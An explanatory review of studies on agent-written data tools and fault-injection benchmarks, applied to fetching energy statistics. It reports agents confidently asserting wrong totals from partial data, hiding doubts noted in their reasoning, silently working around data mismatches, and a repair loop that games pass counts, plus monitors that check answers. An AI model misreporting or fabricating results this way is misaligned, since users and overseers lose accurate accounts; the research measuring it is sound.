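Four questions account for almost all of the remaining errors in the held-out test. Three of them involve unusual inputs, such as a null (a value the system left blank) or a negative number in the denominator of a ratio. Neither the procedure nor the labelled cases covered these inputs, so no test failed and the repair loop did not fix the errors. An agent could miss blank hours in a grid operator's demand data in the same way if the months it tests on happen to be complete.

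The remaining question is whether a conveyor belt is empty enough to take workers off it. For each quadrant of the belt, the procedure requires an average over the five minutes up to the latest reading, ignoring anything older than ten minutes. The first draft of the function was almost right, but it left out a reading exactly on the five-minute mark and failed six labelled cases. After two rounds of repair, the function failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure, because it averaged the full ten minutes.

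Constructed readings for a belt that is emptying make the difference visible. Say it is 80% full at 11:50, 60% at 11:55 and 40% at noon:

| Version | Readings it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | 11:55 and 12:00 | 50% |
| First draft | 12:00 only | 40% |
| After repair | 11:50, 11:55 and 12:00 | 60% |

If the threshold were 55%, the first draft would give the right verdict here and the repaired version the wrong one. All three agree when the belt stays full or stays empty, so most labelled cases don't distinguish between them. A repair loop that optimizes for the number of passed cases can therefore replace a small bug with a larger conceptual error.

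Kujanpää and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 to find out whether better models or better instructions would help. With the original materials, the stronger model reached 94.5%, no improvement on GLM-4.7. It reached 96.6% after they added labelled cases for the odd inputs, and 99.9% after they also clarified the ambiguous instruction. Amazon didn't deploy these versions.

Production use on more than 5,000 alarms exposed a kind of error that tests on held-out cases had missed. One function read a data source that counted all events so far, while the procedure referred only to events that were still active. The function passed its offline tests but returned "true" unusually often on live data. Another source switched its format from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. In both cases, a monitoring agent that reviews the functions' logged inputs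 and outputs in batches spotted the unusual pattern. In a third case, a function raised an error each time it ran because a field had a different data type in the live system than in the offline one. The old agents, which wrote new code each time, had been adjusting for that difference without reporting it.

An offline test can miss such errors because of how Amazon made the labels. Experts explained the logic of each question, and the team turned it into a program that labelled historical snapshots of the data. The held-out cases came from the same program and snapshots, so they could show that a function departed from the experts' logic, but not that a live source differed from the snapshots. People had also already written code to answer all 44 questions before the pipeline wrote anything, though for a different data source.

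People who want an energy statistic may not need a program like that, which few of them have. With only five labelled cases per question, 91.8% of the functions Opus wrote for the pipeline were still perfect. A version with no labels reached 91.6%. In that version, GLM-4.7 wrote ten candidate functions, a majority vote determined the right answers, and stronger models did the judging and diagnosis. With only one candidate, the result dropped by 8.6 percentage points.

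### Tools written from a loose request, or from working code

In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the model choose each function's inputs and outputs, which Amazon's engineers had specified themselves. They collected 86 working MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, with 508 tools between them. A model received a description of what users need, without the original tools' names or parameters, and had to design and program a replacement server. The researchers compared the replacement's output with the original's on 9,441 recorded and synthetic test calls. They tested each model both in a single pass and as an agent that could run and fix its code for up to ten steps.

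| Score (0 to 1) | Gemini 3 Flash, single pass | Gemini 3 Flash, agent | GPT-5.1, single pass | GPT-5.1, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server starts and responds | 0.140 | 0.977 | 0.759 | 0.941 |
| Tools resemble the originals in name and parameters | 0.116 | 0.912 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Output on ordinary tests | 0.084 | 0.448 | 0.281 | 0.421 |
| Output with edge cases and invalid inputs added | 0.037 | 0.255 | 0.161 | 0.246 |

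The generated tools were far more likely to run when the agent could execute code while writing them. Their output also improved, but even Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 14 models on these tests, scored below half, and only about a quarter when edge cases were included. An agent that tests a draft by running it learns much more about crashes than about wrong results.

Half of each output score measures whether the fields in the reply match the expected ones, and half measures how similar the reply's text is to the expected text, so the score is not the share of correct answers. A function that returned an average demand of 45,000 megawatts instead of 50,000, in the right field, would get full marks for the first half and probably most of the second. A function that returned the correct figure under a different field name would score much lower, although a wrong figure is usually the worse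 error for a data-fetching tool.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. Gemini 3 Flash's score with edge cases is 0.726 in the discussion but 0.255 in the results table, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Xia and colleagues also left out servers that require an access key, and EIA's API requires one.

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* describes ToolMaker, an agent that builds tools from code that already works. It receives a task description, a scientific paper's code repository and one example call without the expected result. It writes a function, runs the example and asks a model whether the output looks plausible. If not, it diagnoses the problem and tries again. With GPT-4o, ToolMaker produced 12 correct tools out of 15, judged by 124 checks in total on two or three held-out calls per tool. OpenHands, a general programming agent, produced 3 out of 15 with the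 same model.

One tool that ToolMaker generated uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict which of its parts touch each other. It worked on two held-out sequences but failed on a third, which contained a placeholder for a masked position, because the example call used to develop the tool had no placeholder. When the researchers added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. The equivalent for a function that downloads hourly data would be to develop it on a full year that includes a clock change and some missing hours, instead of a single week in January.

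The 80% figure warrants some caution because the researchers chose repositories they had managed to install and run themselves. Many of the checks also test the dimensions or range of a result, so a slightly wrong number could pass.

### Why the results are so far apart

| Study | What the agent had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaliyev and Maryanskyy | A task in an unfamiliar format | 3.2% of tools got any held-out input right |
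| Xia and colleagues | A description of users' needs, and a place to run code | Output score of 0.448 at best |
| *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* | Working code and one example call | 80% of tools passed every check |
| Kujanpää and colleagues | A written procedure, real replies and labelled answers | 94.5% of functions got every held-out case right |

Differences in the strictness of the pass rules can't explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, because applying either rule to both would widen it. Under Amazon's rule, at most 7 of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's 222 tools would pass. Under Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's rule, hardly any Amazon function would count as rotten, since those that failed usually missed at most three cases.

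The comparison does favour Amazon's functions, because they only had to return a true-or-false verdict. Such a function can calculate 52 instead of 50 and still return the right verdict, as long as the threshold isn't between the two. A decoder has to get every field right, and a function that reports a number has to get that number right. If Kujanpää and colleagues had marked the numbers behind the verdicts, their 94.5% might well have been lower.

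The model matters a good deal. With the trace, the labels and the repair loop, GLM-4.7 got 94.5% of the functions perfect, while GLM-4.7 Flash got 65.8%. But even Flash reached 56.4% with only the written procedure, so the choice of model alone probably doesn't explain the near-zero figure in the other study.

Real replies and labelled answers don't explain most of the gap either, since GLM-4.7 reached 75.7% without them, though they close much of what remains. The most likely main cause is therefore the specification. Each Amazon function came with a description of what to compute and a fixed form for its input and output. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's agents saw one task at a time, while the hidden tests covered everything a tool of that kind should handle, and nobody had told the agents this. This is an inference across studies that differ in many ways, and no one has run the decisive experiment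 of giving the Haiku agents a full specification and replaying their tools.

An agent that writes a function for EIA's data is somewhere in the middle. It has a manual with the usual gaps and contradictions, and it can look at real replies, but it seldom has labelled answers. The request is often as vague as Amazon's averaging window. For example, "average demand last year" doesn't specify the time zone, how to treat blank hours, or whether to use the reported or the adjusted series. Amazon's closest setup used the procedure and the live data trace, without the repair loop. In that setup, 84.9% of GLM-4.7's functions were perfect, so about one in seven gave a wrong answer on at least one case. This is a rough guide at best, because the trace included three graded answers and the functions only had to return a verdict.

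## Experiments that give agents incomplete or faulty data

An agent that receives bad data from a tool can still notice the problem before it answers. Researchers measure how often agents do this through fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a tool or altering its output and observing how the agent responds. The experiments below mostly use tools that people wrote, so they show how agents react to bad data, whatever produced it.

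### Half the rows and a confident total

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. It has 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails.

When the agent makes a particular call, it gets one of nine faults instead of the normal reply. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up on half of all retries, while the other six faults never do. One of those six is "partial success", in which the call appears to work but returns only some of the rows or, in web replies, altered numbers.

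Four models each went through 525 faulted runs, for a total of 2,100. A judge model compared their final answers with the known answers. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. "Fabrication" is a little harsh, since it also covers correct arithmetic on incomplete data.

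| Outcome (% of faulted runs) | Correct | Honest failure | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| All four | 45.6 | 37.1 | 17.3 |

In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported a plausible total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. The draft function for Texas makes the same mistake with a full year of hourly data.

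The type of fault made a large difference:

| Outcome (% of runs, all models) | Correct | Honest failure | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 27.8 | 13.9 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 53.4 | 13.2 |
| Script exits with an error | 55.6 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
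| Not found | 58.6 | 30.3 | 11.1 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 38.6 | 6.1 |

Partial data produced the most wrong answers from every model, including 27.2% from DeepSeek-V4. The 38.3% rate of wrong answers probably understates the effect. Of the 324 runs used to calculate it, 17 never reached the faulty call, and in 84 more the fault changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row. That leaves 223 runs in which the agent received damaged data. If all the wrong answers came from those runs, the rate would be about 56%.

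Kaynar and colleagues calculate that fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in wrong assertions and the model 3.8%, and conclude that the fault matters more. Both shares are small, so much of the variation must depend on the task and on chance.

### Why partial data gets through

Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives them, doesn't retry the call or flag the problem, and bases its answer on them. One might instead expect the agent to retry a broken call until it runs out of steps and then make up an answer.

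Part of their evidence comes from retry counts. On faults that never clear up, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once gave a confident wrong answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. This is weaker support than it looks because a truncated reply isn't a visible failure, so runs with partial data mostly fall into the low-retry group and raise its error rate. When access was denied, the rate of wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

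Agents received partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of those, they repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in a wrong assertion. It's unclear whether repeating the call more would have helped, because agents repeated it more than once in only 55 runs and the environment keeps returning damaged data.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the content of the tool's reply, keeping the tool, the timing of the fault and its persistence the same.

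| What the call returned (% of runs) | Correct | Honest failure | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0 | 22.8 | 35.2 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| A notice that the data was unavailable | 60.5 | 23.5 | 16.0 |

Honest failures hardly change between the rows. An explicit denial here mainly led more agents to the right answer, presumably because they looked for the other route. (Permission errors in the main experiment led to far more honest failures, perhaps because they were harder to work around.) The gap was small for Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% against 33%, so most of that model's wrong answers must have had other causes.

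When Kaynar and colleagues also made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but wrong assertions rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Writing out the reasoning seems to let an agent note that a result looks incomplete. Telling the agents to report missing data and never invent a value lowered wrong assertions from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data they went from 38% to 40%, since the instruction doesn't help an agent that thinks it has all the rows.

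Truncation is much less harmful if it removes the answer altogether. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool replies without a usable value, such as an account balance that was cut off or blacked out. A response counted as dishonest if it asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. Under a prompt like those of deployed agents, no responses were dishonest when the tool reply was marked as an error. When the reply was marked "ok" and a redaction label replaced the value, 45.3% were dishonest, compared with only 3.5% when the reply broke off before the value. The one number the user wanted was then visibly missing, whereas a sales table with half its rows, or a reply that stops at EIA's row limit, still contains many numbers to add up.

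Agents also pass on data they have already questioned. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted wrong values in the results of web searches, code runs and summaries by other models. In the code tasks, two Qwen models noted a conflict while reasoning in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they then reported the planted value. Across the search and code tasks, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted value.

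### A monitor that compares the answer with the tool outputs

To reduce wrong assertions, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor. Once an error has appeared in a run, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent corrections, up to five times. The agent's final answer then goes through a series of checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
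2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recomputes the result from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under the first check, so that a correct total doesn't count as invented.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. An early version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

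| Outcome (% of faulted runs) | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the model check in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Confident wrong answer | 17.3 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| Confident wrong answer, partial data only | 38.3 | 32.1 | 40.7 |

Correct answers rose by about 20 points for each Llama model but fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, though its wrong assertions also fell, by 6.9 points.

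The monitor does the least about partial data, where it is most needed. Its step-by-step review starts only after an error, and truncated data doesn't produce one, so the monitor did not intervene at all in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final checks can also miss the fault. For the sales table, code would add up only the rows that the agent received and get 32,000, which matches the agent's answer.

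To catch the mistake, a check would need information from outside those rows, such as how many there should have been. The "total" field in EIA's replies would be enough, as long as the function that fetches the data keeps it.

### ToolMaze and ToolFailBench

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses ToolMaze to measure whether an agent can find another way to finish a job after a tool fails. ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases.

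The faults are either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or implicit, where the reply has the right form but the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can affect one call or persist. The researchers generated the tasks from diagrams of the necessary tool calls, so they know every valid sequence of calls and can tell whether an agent recovered.

Nine models took the test, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools might fail. These are the results for two of the stronger ones:

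| Tasks completed (%) | No fault | Explicit, one call | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, one call | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from explicit faults about 37 percentage points more often than from implicit ones. For faults that a single retry would have cleared, the gap was 54 points. Retrying takes very little effort, so the main difficulty with these faults must be detecting that a retry is needed.

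A task in ToolMaze counts as failed whether the agent gave up, took a wrong turn, ran out of steps or reported something false. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 94% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often it gave confident wrong answers.

An agent that recognises a fault may still need help working around it. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) reran 80 of the harder tasks with implicit faults on four DeepSeek and Qwen models, which completed 10.9%. Attaching a warning to suspicious results, with a list of other tools to try, raised this to 28.1%. In a separate comparison, a warning without the list did no better than no warning.

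*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests almost the opposite ability, using 1,000 questions on finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model has to call a tool, which returns a value deliberately different from the one the model is likely to remember. The model passes such a question if it calls the tool and reports the value returned. The other 250 questions need no tool.

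Of 19 models, Grok-4.3 scored highest at 86.3% and Llama 3.1 8B lowest at 47.3%. Grok-4.3 failed mostly by not calling the tool (11.8%) and seldom by ignoring the result (1.7%). By a stricter automatic count, which can mark a faithful paraphrase as a failure, the median model ignored the result in 12.2% of the finance cases but only 0.7% of the cybersecurity ones. These medians exclude two Llama models that called tools for nearly everything. Soni suggests that remembered figures such as share prices compete with the new value. An agent could likewise fetch last year's electricity demand correctly and then report a figure from memory.

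A good score on ToolFailBench therefore doesn't show that a model can handle faulty data. A model that treats every tool result as correct would score very well, and it would also report the $32,000 without a caveat.

### Do stronger models do better?

Stronger models often handle faulty data better. In RetryRealistic, DeepSeek-V4 made about a fifth as many wrong assertions as Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer planted values, though not with every tool. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted the tool results of agents solving mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and from 100% to 81.5% for the stronger Claude Sonnet. Each of the lower figures comes from fewer than 30 trials, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

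Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 in RetryRealistic but made more than three times as many wrong assertions. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on web search, each model adopted roughly half of the planted values. When the models had already answered a question correctly without searching, they still switched to the planted answer 33% to 40% of the time.

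Zhu and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in model size is associated with a 17.9-point rise in completion of fault-free tasks, but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery from faults. The comparison covers only six open-weight models from several companies. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 35-billion- and 397-billion-parameter models completed almost the same share of fault-free tasks (41.5% and 42.0%), so size is a poor measure of ability here. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), which disabled functions and returned clear errors, larger models also scored higher, and every model lost accuracy.

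Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with three pairs of models, where one model in each pair reasons at length before it acts. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the models they were paired with, which appears to conflict with RetryRealistic, where removing the written reasoning made agents worse.

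Both results can be true because Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same agent worked, whereas Kraishan compared different models and counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. A model can raise a doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer, as happened in the Qwen runs.

A better model probably helps most when the data contains a clue to the error, such as a negative stock count or a result that contradicts a well-known fact. Without such a clue, it can do little. Dip and colleagues made a catalogue service ignore a filter and return only a count, so the agent couldn't inspect the records. Seven open models answered wrongly in 74.0% of the runs with this fault, and three GPT-5.6 models in 70.2%.

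A generated tool can put an agent in the same position. An agent that reads the 5,000 rows of hourly demand itself may see that the dates stop in July, but the draft function returns only a single average, without dates. None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models may be better at looking for clues, but they would still need a tool whose output contains some.

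### How often do the faults occur?

The researchers choose how often a fault occurs, and in RetryRealistic they planned one for every run in the results above. The 38.3% is therefore the share of wrong answers given a fault. To get an overall rate, one also needs to know what share of ordinary requests have a fault, *f*:

overall error rate = *f* × (error rate with a fault) + (1 − *f*) × (error rate without one)

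If agents went wrong 38.3% of the time after receiving partial data, this would add 0.8 wrong answers per 100 requests if 2% of requests returned partial data, and 9.6 if 25% did. Dip and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for ignored filters and other silent faults. If a quarter of all tasks had a fault, the 74.0% error rate on those tasks would lead to an overall error rate of 24.6%, including mistakes on tasks without a fault.

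RetryRealistic's combined figure of 17.3% also depends on how many runs each of the nine faults got. An agent that fetches data from a service with frequent timeouts and no row limit would do better than that, and one that often receives truncated tables would do worse.

Nobody has measured *f* for agents that fetch official data, and the probes of 15 research services don't provide it. For a saved tool, *f* also depends on what people ask. The draft function for Texas, for example, reaches the row limit every time someone compares whole years, but never when they only want monthly figures.

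## Benchmarks on official and energy data, and audits of failed runs

In fault injection, researchers decide how much bad data an agent gets. Benchmarks that send agents to real statistics sites and electricity markets leave the sources unaltered, so their scores reflect whatever problems normally occur. But most grade only the final answer, so their scores don't separate mistakes in fetching the data from mistakes in using it.

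### From statistics websites to electricity markets

*EconWebArena* (Liu and Quan, 2025) tested agents on 360 questions to be answered from 82 websites, including those of the EIA, central banks and national statistics offices. One question asks for the average price of regular gasoline in California in the week of 24 March 2025, which was $4.418 a gallon. The agents worked in a browser, clicking and typing instead of calling an API. An answer counted only if the number matched exactly and the agent gave a URL on the right website.

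In May 2025, the best of the six models, o4-mini, got 46.9% of the questions right, while people got 93.3%. Liu and Quan then went through 64 of o4-mini's failures:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The site blocked the agent or didn't load | 16 |
| The agent took the wrong number from the right page | 16 |
| The agent didn't find the page | 15 |
| The agent misread a chart or image | 9 |
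| The agent couldn't operate the page | 8 |

A function that calls an API avoids the last two problems. It can still select the wrong data, for example by filtering for the wrong sector, and give the user a wrong figure from a good source.

*How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnergyEvals, a set of 243 tasks on US electricity markets written by people who had worked in energy consulting and engineering. In 107 of the tasks, the agent must retrieve and analyse market data, such as the monthly average price at a Texas trading hub in 2023. Another 86 are about regulations and market rules, and the remaining 50 require modelling, such as calculating what a battery would have to cost to earn a given return.

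The agents could query a database of market data from four grid operators, call the Grid Status data service, search the web and run Python. People had therefore written most of the data-fetching tools, and the agents wrote the queries and any analysis code.

Three models graded each answer, and the median grade counted. A number was right if it fell within a tolerance, such as 10%. For answers that mixed numbers and text, the graders looked for up to five expected facts and gave partial credit, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the answers were right.

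| Accuracy (0 to 1) | All tasks | Data tasks | 30 harder tasks, with domain tools | The same 30, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 Max Thinking | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
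| GPT-5-mini | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Every model did better on the data tasks than on the rest, but even the best one lost nearly a quarter of the credit on them. Very little of that loss came from agents giving up. GPT-5.2 returned a usable response to every data task and still scored 0.75. Akinpelu and colleagues don't report how many of the poor answers came with a warning, so silent failures, as the graders saw them, account for at most the 0.25 that GPT-5.2 lost.

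With a 10% tolerance, the graders would have missed some of the errors that data services cause. In the earlier example of a region with an average demand of 50 gigawatts, a function that hit EIA's row limit returned 49.1 or 53.4, and both would pass. A gasoline price of $4.00 instead of $4.418 would also pass, though EconWebArena would reject it.

Errors of analysis, by contrast, can lower the score even when the agent fetches the right data. One EnergyEvals question asks how weekday and weekend prices in Texas differed "in the summer of 2023". An agent could fetch every price correctly and still lose the point because it started summer on 21 June and the expert started it on 1 June. A careful analyst might ask which dates were meant, but the instructions tell the agent not to, and Akinpelu and colleagues count a request for clarification as a failure. Such requests account for most of GPT-5-mini's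 failures to answer.

The overall score is also sensitive to a few tasks. It weights the eight combinations of subject and difficulty equally, so the three hard tasks about regulations determine an eighth of each model's overall score. Among the data tasks, the 13 easy ones count as much as the 61 medium ones.

Current agents would probably score higher. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and Akinpelu and colleagues ran those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at low reasoning effort to limit costs.

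### Taking the tools away

The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on 30 medium and hard tasks. Akinpelu and colleagues withheld some of the domain tools, and accuracy fell for all seven models, with three losing at least half their score. The margins of error are large with only 30 tasks (Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.54 ± 0.16 to 0.33 ± 0.13), but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all seven.

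The experiment doesn't isolate whether tools written by people work better than tools agents write for themselves, although its results appear to favor the former. EnergyEvals' domain tools include a program that calculates the best way to run a battery, so an agent without them may have lost that program as well as a data source. It may also have had no access to the market data at all, in which case writing better code wouldn't have helped. A fair comparison would give one agent a finished client and another only the documentation and an access key for the same service.

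A second comparison suggests that choosing a source wasn't the main difficulty. Akinpelu and colleagues tested 61 tasks in two versions, one that named the source and one that didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.68 with the source named and 0.72 without, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.71 and 0.70. The agents used much the same tools either way, apart from a few more web searches when the source wasn't named. Presumably the choice was easy because the right database was already among the tools, so an agent that starts from the open web could do worse.

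Tests of newer models use other questions. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and seven other models 300 questions about power equipment. The agents had to combine hourly readings from 761 devices with about 25,000 inspection reports, fault reports and other documents, using at most 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. The best model scored 74.2% on a measure of both retrieval and reasoning. All the data is synthetic, and the program that generated it kept the readings and reports consistent with each other. Data from real agencies is less consistent, so a model with the same score could have more trouble with it. However, a longer time limit might have raised the score.

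A model's score can also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.56 on EnergyEvals but 0.900 on *EnergyAgentBench* (Curcio, 2026), the highest score among nine models. The EnergyAgentBench tasks include choosing a region for a data centre using live data, some of it from EIA and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Curcio sorted 135 failures by cause, and in 70% of them (about 95) the agent had mishandled blank values in NREL's cost projections. If those projections had been complete, the benchmark would have recorded far fewer failures.

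### Programs written for Eurostat's live API

Several benchmarks from 2026 use official statistics but hand the agent the files:

- *LongDA* (2026) has 505 questions on the raw data and documentation of 17 US national surveys.
- Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, froze two years of city service requests, weather records and census data for four US cities.
- *OGD4All* (2026) makes the agent choose from 430 datasets published by the city of Zurich, and 30 of its 199 questions have no answer in the data.

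Fixed files make the scoring repeatable, but they also remove the data service, with its row limits and default settings.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on writing Python programs that query the live API of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Of all these tests, this one is the closest to the draft function for Texas, although each program served only one task.

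Necula gave the model 30 tasks, such as finding the gap between female and male unemployment or ranking countries on some measure. Each task included the name of the dataset, so the model never had to look for it. The model tried every task three times under each of four arrangements, for 90 runs per arrangement. An answer was exactly right only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, output shape, values and unit were all correct.

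| What the model got | Programs that ran | Exactly right | Ran but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 71 | 25 | 46 (64.8% of those that ran) |
| The task and a metadata card | 69 | 46 | 23 (33.3%) |
| The card, up to three attempts, error messages | 90 | 69 | 21 (23.3%) |
| The card, up to three attempts, no error messages | 87 | 69 | 18 (20.7%) |

The metadata card lists the dataset's dimensions, its codes and what its units mean. Without the card, 39 of the 90 runs ended with the wrong filters, such as the wrong population group or measure, compared with only four when the card was provided. Many wrong figures therefore came from guessed codes, and a list of the valid ones prevented most of the guessing. Eurostat's data service had accepted the requests behind those wrong figures without returning an error.

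Retries also raised the share of exact answers, by 11 to 16 percentage points. The full increase was 26 points, from 46 exact answers in the second arrangement to 69 in both the third and the fourth. Necula credits the retries with all of it, but some of it looks like luck. Retries produced 14 of the 69 exact answers in the third arrangement and 10 in the fourth. The other 55 and 59 came from first attempts, which used the same prompt that had produced 46 in the second arrangement.

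Even that gain has little to do with silent failure. The model got another attempt only if the harness rejected its program, the program crashed, or the output had the wrong format, so it could not retry after a program ran and returned the wrong statistic. In the second arrangement, 21 programs failed to run, 15 of them because they imported a common Python module that the harness banned. The number of exact answers was 69 both with and without the error messages.

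Under the best arrangement, 18 of the programs that ran (20.7%) still gave wrong answers. Seven answers had the wrong unit, six the wrong shape (for instance, a list instead of a single number), three the wrong filters and two the wrong values. A user might spot a wrong shape at once, so the share of answers that would mislead a user is probably lower than 20.7%. But Necula recorded only the first fault in each answer, so some of those with the wrong shape may also have contained wrong numbers.

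A mistake in the benchmark lowered the model's score by more than 20 percentage points in a first run of Necula's experiment. Necula didn't tell the model which label to use for the entries in a ranking, or whether to write units as codes or in words, but the scoring program accepted only one version of each. With three attempts and error messages, the model scored 53.3%. Once the instructions were complete, it scored 76.7%, and regrading the original answers with a more lenient rule for ranking labels gave 74.4%. Some of the 215 generated tools that failed every held-out input in Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's test may also have failed because of unspecified formatting.

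The study was small, testing one model on 30 tasks, and the model's extended reasoning was switched off. Necula also didn't rerun the programs for other years or countries, so it is unknown how many of the 69 exact answers came from reusable code.

### What went wrong in 580 failed runs

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs of an agent called DS-STAR to find out whether anyone would have noticed the failures, which benchmark scores don't measure. DS-STAR analyses data files by writing code and has a model check its progress. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, and 580 of its runs scored zero. In 405 of those runs, it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem.

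There are three ways to turn the 405 into a percentage:

| Silent errors as a share of | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that scored zero | 405 of 580 | 69.8% |
| Results that the agent delivered | 405 of 970 | 41.8% |
| All tasks | 405 of 1,054 | 38.4% |

Yan and colleagues lead with 69.8%, the share of failures that stay hidden, which is easy to misread as the chance that an answer from the agent is silently wrong. This share can rise while an agent gets better. If DS-STAR's developers fixed the 84 runs that produced no result and changed nothing else, it would rise to about 82% (405 of 496), with the same 405 bad answers. Someone who has a result from the agent needs the second rate, which leaves out those 84 runs, while someone deciding whether to use the agent at all needs the third, along with the number of tasks it can't finish.

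The most common errors were in scope or selection, where the agent used the wrong records or the wrong part of the data. These affected 17.6% of delivered results. Wrong transformations, such as faulty joins, affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong output and fabricated or unsupported data together affected another 11.8%.

One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent made a transformation error by joining the tables without specifying how their rows matched, so the database paired each row of one with every row of the other and returned a well-formed table of 25 rows. In another case, a join succeeded but dropped a year without warning. Similarly, if a function joined electricity demand to fuel prices by month and the price series was missing a month, the result would have one row fewer and no visible gap.

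Finding the right files was a fairly small part of the problem. DS-STAR scored 0.484 on KramaBench when it had to search a large collection of files and 0.580 when it received the right ones, so about four fifths of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 remained. KramaBench was the only one of the three benchmarks that Yan and colleagues ran both ways.

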